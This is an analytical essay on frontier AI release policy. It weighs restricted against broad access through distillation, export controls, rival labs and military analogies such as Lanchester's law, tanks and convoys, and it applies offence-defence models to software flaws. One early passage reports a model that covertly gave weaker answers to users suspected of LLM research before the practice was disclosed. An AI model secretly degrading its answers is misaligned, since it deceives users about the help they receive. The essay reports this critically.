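Anthropic and OpenAI often gave major business customers early access to their strongest models, according to the CNBC report *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Choosing large companies can make sense for security, but it also let JPMorgan look for flaws in its own systems before competing banks without access could check theirs.

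Nobody has published evidence that JPMorgan gained customers or money from its early access. The advantage was probably limited because Anthropic restricted Project Glasswing to defensive security work, as Fortune (2026) reported. Early access for general use would be a much larger advantage, since a company could use the model to build products that its competitors couldn't yet build.

In August, the White House showed its framework for testing models to a selected group of technology companies and generally excluded smaller and open-source developers. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that more than 25 organisations asked the administration to publish the framework. The companies that saw it can prepare for the tests, but there is no documented case of a small developer losing a launch or a customer because of the secrecy.

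Fable 5 shows how a developer can disadvantage competitors even in a broad release. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, an essay from DeepLearning.AI, says that Anthropic secretly weakened the model's answers to users it suspected of doing research on language models, and presents this as a move against competitors.

Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) describes the hidden safeguard as a defence against distillation, and reports that Anthropic apologised and made it visible two days after the launch. It is hard to tell from the safeguard alone whether Anthropic wanted to slow dangerous research or a rival's research, because the same refusal would slow both.

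### Countries without access

In *Cut Off*, Leicht expects access to the best models to be scarce outside the US soon, because developers will restrict it to prevent misuse and distillation, they won't have enough computing power for everyone, and the US government will use access as leverage in disputes over trade and other matters.

Leicht contrasts AI with ordinary software. Microsoft can sell another copy of a program at almost no cost, so a country with many customers has bargaining power. Each new AI customer, however, uses chips that could serve somebody else. Falling prices don't solve this problem. A model as good as Mythos may be cheap next year, but its successor won't be, and a country will need the successor if its economic rivals or attackers have it.

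The June export controls soon showed that Washington could cut off foreign users overnight, but they lasted less than three weeks. The long-term division between countries that Leicht predicts has not appeared in access to public models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all put new flagships on general sale in November, and Anthropic cut Fable's price by a fifth. The division is much clearer for restricted security models, since most countries had no Glasswing partner even after the June expansion.

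Leicht proposes that other countries offer American companies cheap energy for data centres in return for guaranteed access to the best models. A country could cut off the power if a company broke the agreement, and that threat would give the company a reason to lobby Washington against restrictions. Such a contract might have helped end the June controls sooner, but it is unlikely to have prevented them, because Anthropic faced criminal penalties if it ignored the order.

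The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, argues that release restrictions let a few companies and US agencies decide who may use AI and what answers they get. It says restrictions also draw money and attention away from repairing weak systems. It expects some countries to choose Chinese models if the US can withhold American ones at will. But it concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos.

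Releasing a hosted model to more people does little to reduce the developer's control over its answers. For example, Anthropic applied a hidden safeguard to Fable 5, which anyone could buy.

### Does broad release speed up the race?

The main reply to these complaints is that a broad release also helps rivals, who can distil the model or use it in their own research.

The best evidence comes from what happened when distillation became harder. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but had not done so by 26 November. One of Reuters' sources attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation, and another said such safeguards had also slowed Moonshot. If the sources are right, access to American models had previously helped both companies develop faster.

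The sources are anonymous, though, and new US limits on renting chips abroad took effect on 19 November. Moonshot fears that the time between its major models could double from six months to a year, but because of those chip limits, not distillation. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* estimates that Chinese models could soon trail by nine months, up from three to six months, but that estimate can't separate the two causes either.

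Slower rivals would give the leading companies more time for safety work, but the leaders may not use it that way. The American companies released several flagship models in the same month that Z.ai fell behind schedule. Customers would also lose some of the price pressure that cheap rivals create. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5, according to Yeni Şafak.

In Qi's model, when a company that is behind publishes its weights, customers find it easier to switch, so being first becomes less valuable. But the leader expects this and hurries to sell its model before the open one arrives. Qi can't say which effect is stronger.

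American developers want an exemption from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against distillation and other security threats. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes granting it if they agree to publish the weights of capable models on a predictable schedule, once those models pass independent risk evaluations.

If the exemption also covered release dates, companies could make the binding promises to wait that Qi recommends. But in Qi's example, waiting more than doubles what each company earns, so regulators would have to make sure that companies were delaying for safety and not just for profit.

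## Do military lessons about concentrating and dispersing force apply?

Commanders have to decide whether to keep their forces together or spread them out, and developers face a similar choice between narrow and broad release. The traditional military advice is to concentrate superior strength at one point, even if that leaves others weakly held. For AI, this might mean giving the strongest models to a few excellent defenders. But armies have also suffered heavy losses by keeping too much in one place, so an analogy with war can support almost any release policy unless whoever draws it explains why concentration helped.

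### Lanchester's square law

The British engineer Lanchester (1916) gave the classic mathematical explanation in *Aircraft in Warfare*, which contrasts fighting with swords and fighting with guns. A swordsman can usually fight only the man in front of him, so extra men have to wait their turn. Soldiers with guns can all fire at the same enemies, so the larger side has more people shooting and takes less fire per person.

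Suppose two armies have b and r soldiers, and each soldier puts opponents out of action at a constant rate, M for the first army and N for the second. The armies then shrink at these rates:

db/dt = −N × r and dr/dt = −M × b

The two armies are equally strong if they lose the same share of their soldiers at any moment, so that N × r/b = M × b/r, or M × b² = N × r². An army's strength is therefore the effectiveness of each soldier times the square of the number of soldiers. In one of Lanchester's examples, 500 soldiers with magazine rifles match 1,000 with slower single-shot rifles. By the formula, each of the 500 must be four times as effective as each of the 1,000.

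Under the square law, dividing an army greatly weakens it. If 100 fighters meet 50 equally good ones, about 87 of the 100 survive (the square root of 100² − 50²). If those 87 then meet another 50, about 71 survive. But if the 100 meet all 100 opponents at once, neither side survives.

| Type of fighting | Left after the first 50 | Left after the second 50 | Left after meeting all 100 at once |
|---|---|---|---|
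| Everyone can fire at the same target | 87 | 71 | 0 |
| One against one | 50 | 0 | 0 |

Dividing an army makes no difference when fighters face each other one-on-one. Concentrating force helps only if several fighters can attack the same target and no fighter can be in two places at once.

Real battles often don't follow the square law. Major-General David Henderson, who wrote the preface to Lanchester's book, called the law a most valuable contribution to the art of war but warned that war has too many conflicting factors for exact rules. In *Concentration and Asymmetry in Air Combat*, Horwood, MacKay and Price (2014) examined air campaigns such as the Battle of Britain. They found that even air combat, the subject of Lanchester's book, did not obey the law, and that attack and defence worked differently.

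### Who compares AI with warfare?

Military analysts still use models like Lanchester's to study AI weapons. ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won by whoever has the most expendable* describes a RAND Corporation report in which a model from the First World War favours a swarm of 950 cheap drones over more capable ones. In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette and colleagues at RAND (2026) advise the US military to use AI in ways that exploit mass, deception, delegated command and resilience to cyberattacks. Their advice concerns how an army should fight with AI and has little bearing on whether a company should sell a model to the public.

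Other researchers have borrowed the concept of the offence-defence balance, which is how easy it is to attack compared with defending. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) applies it to AI's effects on society and finds the overall balance unclear and often contentious. Lohn collects nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do, and concludes that AI won't favour the same side in every case.

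The comparisons below between model releases and tanks, convoys, parked aircraft or drones are new illustrations and don't come from these works. The historical figures are the ones military histories commonly give.

### Tanks and lost surprise

The British army first used tanks on 15 September 1916, during the Battle of the Somme. It had 49 tanks, but only about 32 reached their starting points, and many of those broke down or got stuck. The attack gained some ground but also revealed the new weapon to the Germans. Winston Churchill, who had supported the tank's development, was among those who thought the army had wasted the surprise.

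On 20 November 1917, the British used 476 tanks together at Cambrai and advanced about five miles in places on the first day, a long way by the standards of the Western Front. But they lost the use of 179 tanks that day, and German counter-attacks soon regained much of the ground.

The tank analogy suggests that a small early release of an AI model may reveal a capability before that capability can achieve much. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview, for example, showed attackers and rival developers what a model of its kind could do. A developer that followed the analogy would prepare in secret until many defenders could use the model at once.

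But the early attack also taught the British how tanks broke down and what the crews needed. By 1917 the Germans had dug wider trenches to stop tanks, and the British brought bundles of wood to fill them. The attack at Cambrai still surprised the Germans, partly because the British didn't begin with the usual long bombardment. A limited release can teach a developer in the same way. OpenAI, for example, learned from the few employees who used its long-running model.

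The analogy also fails if the developer releases the model to everyone, because a public release gives attackers and defenders the same tool. Britain could use tanks without giving any to Germany, which had seen the British tanks but built only about 20 of its own before the First World War ended. Attackers can download a publicly released model instead of having to build their own.

The lesson about surprise does apply to patches, since attackers learn about the flaw from a patch released early. Manufacturers that share code can prepare their patches in private and publish them on the same day.

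### Convoys and shared protection

In April 1917, German submarines sank more than 800,000 tons of shipping. The British navy had resisted grouping merchant ships into escorted convoys, partly because it thought a group would be an easier target. After the navy introduced ocean convoys that year, the convoys lost under 1% of their ships, while the loss rate for ships sailing alone was several times higher.

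During the Second World War, the physicist Patrick Blackett and his colleagues found that larger convoys were safer than smaller ones. Convoys averaging 32 ships lost 2.5% of them, while those averaging 54 lost 1.1%.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose 500 ships sail alone, and submarines find 10% of them and sink 30% of those, or 15 ships. Now suppose they sail in ten convoys of 50, and a convoy is about as hard to find as a single ship. The submarines find one convoy and sink three ships before the escorts drive them away.

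The closest AI equivalent of a military escort is probably a shared defence that protects organisations too small to defend themselves, the way Microsoft's Windows patches protect hospitals. A hosted model's monitoring team also resembles an escort, since it can watch all of the model's users for misuse.

Protection is easier to share in software than at sea. An escort that protects one convoy can't protect another at the same time, but Microsoft can send the same patch to every customer. Making more copies of the model or the patch also doesn't make existing copies less effective, so distributing them widely doesn't weaken anyone the way dividing an army does.

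However, a single failure can do far more damage in software than in a convoy. A submarine usually can't sink a whole convoy because it runs out of torpedoes or has to flee from the escorts. An attacker who finds one flaw in widely used software can exploit it against every customer who hasn't installed the fix. So shared software is as safe as a convoy only if the vendor can fix flaws quickly and customers install the fixes.

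An attacker also needs only one flaw to get in, so a break-in can remain likely even after most flaws are repaired. Suppose a company's software has 100 such flaws, and an attacker has a 20% chance of finding each one. If the company repairs 95, the attacker still has a 67% chance of finding at least one of the other five (1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>).

Defence is usually less hopeless than this suggests, because an attacker often needs to get past several protections. If the company has three independent layers and the attacker has a 67% chance of getting through each, the chance of getting through all three is about 30%. Lohn notes both that attackers need only one success and that they must penetrate every defence. Which point applies depends on whether a single flaw gives the attacker what they want.

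### Parked aircraft and a single point of loss

Before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, the US Army commander in Hawaii, Walter Short, was more worried about saboteurs than about an air raid. He had aircraft parked close together so that soldiers could guard them more easily, but this also made them easy to bomb. About 350 Japanese aircraft destroyed 188 US aircraft and damaged 159 more.

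The British navy made nearly the opposite mistake in July 1942. It expected German warships to attack an Arctic convoy called PQ 17, so it ordered the merchant ships to scatter. The warships never reached them, but submarines and aircraft attacked the unprotected ships one by one and sank 24 of the 35.

Concentration was a sensible precaution against sabotage, and dispersal would have been sensible against a battleship, but both decisions failed because the danger came from somewhere else. A developer that keeps its model in a few places must likewise consider which danger it wants to reduce.

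If every selected defender depends on the same hosted model, a technical failure or a government order can cut them all off at once. The US directive of June led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Commey lists correlated service failure among the one-time losses that controlled access can cause. Open weights avoid this loss because users with their own copies and hardware can keep running the model.

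Spreading a model's weights across more sites doesn't reduce the damage from a theft, and it gives thieves more places to try. If an air force spreads its aircraft evenly over ten airfields, a raid on one of them can destroy only a tenth of the fleet, but if a developer keeps the full weights in ten data centres, a thief who gets into any one of them can copy the entire model.

### Drones and an advantage that fades

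Both Russia and Ukraine use drones heavily. In *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*, a September 2024 talk, Scharre says that people still control most of them remotely. The simplest attack drones cost a few hundred dollars. That same month, President Vladimir Putin said Russia had supplied its forces with about 140,000 drones in 2023 and planned to produce ten times as many in 2024. Soon afterwards, President Volodymyr Zelensky said Ukraine had contracts for 1.5 million that year. These are the governments' own figures, but both sides were almost certainly making drones on a very large scale.

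A new drone or tactic can give one army an advantage, but the other soon copies it or finds a defence. When radio jamming became common, both sides turned to drones controlled through a long optical fibre, which jammers can't affect. The advantage then goes to the army that adapts and produces fastest.

Restricting a model may also give defenders only a temporary lead if substitutes such as GLM-5.3 keep appearing. The same limit would apply to the Pentagon's proposed exclusive period.

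An AI advantage can disappear even faster than an advantage in drones. Russia and Ukraine have to manufacture every drone, and an attack drone usually destroys itself when it hits its target. But anyone with suitable hardware can run open weights the day they are released, and the developer can't take the copies back.

A hosted model is more like a remotely controlled drone, which Scharre points out depends completely on the connection to its operator. That dependence lets the developer cut off an attacker, but it also means somebody can cut off the defenders.

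However, a temporary lead can be more useful to software defenders than to an army, because the flaws they fix during that time stay fixed after attackers get the model.

### What happens when both sides get better tools?

The tank and drone cases concern the order in which two sides get a new weapon. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) considers what happens when both sides invest more at the same time. This is closer to a broad release, which improves attackers' and defenders' tools together.

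Garfinkel and Dafoe start with the example of an invasion. An attacker can concentrate on one part of a border, while the defender has to cover all of it. When both armies are small, the defender leaves weak points. As both armies grow, more attackers get through at first, but eventually the defender has enough soldiers to cover the whole border. The Maginot Line, France's fortifications along part of its eastern border, left a gap that Germany exploited in 1940. They suggest that France would have fared notably better if both countries had invested twice as much.

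Their example has ten points along the border and an attacker who needs twice the defender's strength to break through at any point. Neither army can usefully put more than one unit of force at a point. If each army has one unit, the attacker gets 0.8 units across. With three units each, the attacker gets 1.2 across. With five units each, the defender can put half a unit at every point, and the attacker gets none across.

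Garfinkel and Dafoe apply the same reasoning to software. They suppose that a program has N flaws, that attackers find A of them and that defenders find D. The two sides search independently, and defenders repair every flaw they find. The expected number of flaws that attackers can use is

A × (N − D)/N

Suppose there are ten flaws, and defenders repair the ones they find. If attackers and defenders each find one, attackers have 0.9 usable flaws on average. If each side finds five, attackers have 2.5, and if each side finds all ten, attackers have none. Better tools for both sides therefore help attackers until each side can find half the flaws, and help defenders after that.

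This helps explain why people disagree about broad release. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and anyone can find 200 of them with the existing public model. The developer can give a better model only to selected defenders or release it to everyone. The table shows how many flaws attackers could use in each defender's software.

| What the new model finds | Selected defenders, restricted release | Defenders left out, restricted release | All defenders, broad release |
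|---|---|---|---|
| 600 of 1,000 flaws | 80 | 160 | 240 |
| 900 of 1,000 flaws | 20 | 160 | 90 |

Defenders with early access are always safest when release is restricted, because they have the better model and attackers don't. A company without early access is also safer under a restricted release if the new model finds 600 flaws, but it would prefer a broad release if the model finds 900. Its preference depends on how thoroughly the model searches, even if attackers' intentions stay the same.

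### Repairing flaws is harder than finding them

The results favour broad release far less if defenders can't repair the flaws they find. By November, open-source maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. If defenders repair only that share, a left-out company faces about 195 usable flaws under restriction and 803 after a broad release of the model that finds 900. These figures exaggerate the difference because maintainers will patch more over time, and some companies repair their own code much faster.

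Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula can include the share of discovered flaws that defenders repair. The next table applies the formula to their example with ten flaws.

| Flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if defenders repair all they find | If they repair half | If they repair 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 4.7 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 4.8 | 7.2 |
| 10 | 0 | 5.0 | 8.8 |

Better tools on both sides eventually help defenders only if defenders repair more than half of the flaws they find. Below that level, each improvement gives attackers more usable flaws.

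*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) similarly objects that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result matters in practice only if companies invest in defence. Leading technology companies may do so, but if a hospital spends nothing more on security, better tools help only its attackers.

Defenders may do better than the table suggests if both sides find the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that automated tools may produce more similar results than human searches. Others had already made many of OpenAI's Linux findings, which gives some support for this. A broad release would probably increase the overlap by giving both sides the same model.

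But overlap helps defenders only if they repair a flaw before attackers use it. Garfinkel and Dafoe's calculation has a single round, so it can't show which side acts first, whereas Commey's model includes that race. Garfinkel and Dafoe also assume that programmers introduce no new flaws during the search.

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, apply this kind of reasoning to one way AI might affect security and warn that the largest effect might come from something nobody has foreseen. They expect the reasoning to be more useful when a technology expands an existing ability than when it creates a new one. By that standard, it suits a model that finds twice as many software flaws better than one that can plan and carry out an entire attack.

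*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) compares how much an extra unit of AI helps attackers and defenders. In its model, the defenders' initial advantage can shrink as they build more AI defences, because attackers can use AI to undermine those defences as well as to strengthen their attacks. Total security doesn't necessarily fall when defenders invest, but each extra unit of defence may achieve less compared with an extra unit of attack.

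The difference from Garfinkel and Dafoe's result depends partly on the kind of defence. A correct patch stays useful however much attackers invest, but a filter or automated monitor may need constant improvement because attackers can use AI to look for ways around it.

### Where defenders can't catch up

Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together guarantee that growing investment will first help attackers and then defenders:

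- A fully protected point is nearly impossible to attack.
- With enough investment, defenders can fully protect every point.
- At lower levels of investment, attackers can exploit points that defenders have left weak.
- Attackers fail overall if they fail at every point, but can achieve something significant by succeeding at one.

Missile defence is their example of a case that probably doesn't meet these conditions. Suppose each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting its target, and defenders fire one at each incoming missile. On average, two missiles get through if attackers fire ten, and 20 get through if they fire 100. So if both sides build more, the ship under attack faces more missiles. To stop this, defenders would have to fill every possible path with interceptors, which would then get in each other's way.

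Software meets the first condition fairly well, because a flaw is useless to attackers once every customer has a working fix. Whether it meets the second is much more doubtful, because defenders would have to find nearly all the flaws in their software and fix them faster than programmers add new ones.

Biology may not meet even the first condition. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxin designed with a somewhat weaker model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. If so, expecting better tools to favour defenders would be a poor reason to release a dangerous biological capability widely.

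### Concentrating engineers and weights

The square law doesn't describe software repair, because exploiting flaws doesn't reduce the number of engineers. Still, defenders have a limited number of engineers, and each can repair only one program at a time.

Suppose ten engineers have to repair ten equally serious flaws, and each repair takes ten weeks of one person's work. If each engineer takes one flaw, all ten repairs are finished after ten weeks. If they can divide each job efficiently and work together on one flaw at a time, they finish one a week. The last repair is still finished after ten weeks, but the average flaw is open for only 5.5 weeks.

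The benefit is greater if they begin with the flaw that endangers the most people, such as one in a widely used firewall.

This argument has limits, because ten people often can't write a small patch ten times as fast as one person. Some jobs also require local knowledge. Commey notes that a wider group of maintainers can cover different code, languages and legal systems, which extra copies of one defensive process would not reach. A government could therefore concentrate its money on the most important systems but hire people who already know them.

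Concentration can also protect the weights. If each site that stores them has an independent 1% chance of theft per year, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1% with one site and about 18% with 20. A developer with fewer sites can also spend more on guarding each one.

But a loss at a concentrated site can be worse. If the only site fails, every defender who relies on the model loses access to it. And if thieves steal a model that only a few organisations can use, they gain an advantage over everyone else that a public model wouldn't give them. A developer can reduce the danger of an outage by keeping a second well-guarded site that can take over, but this gives thieves one more target.
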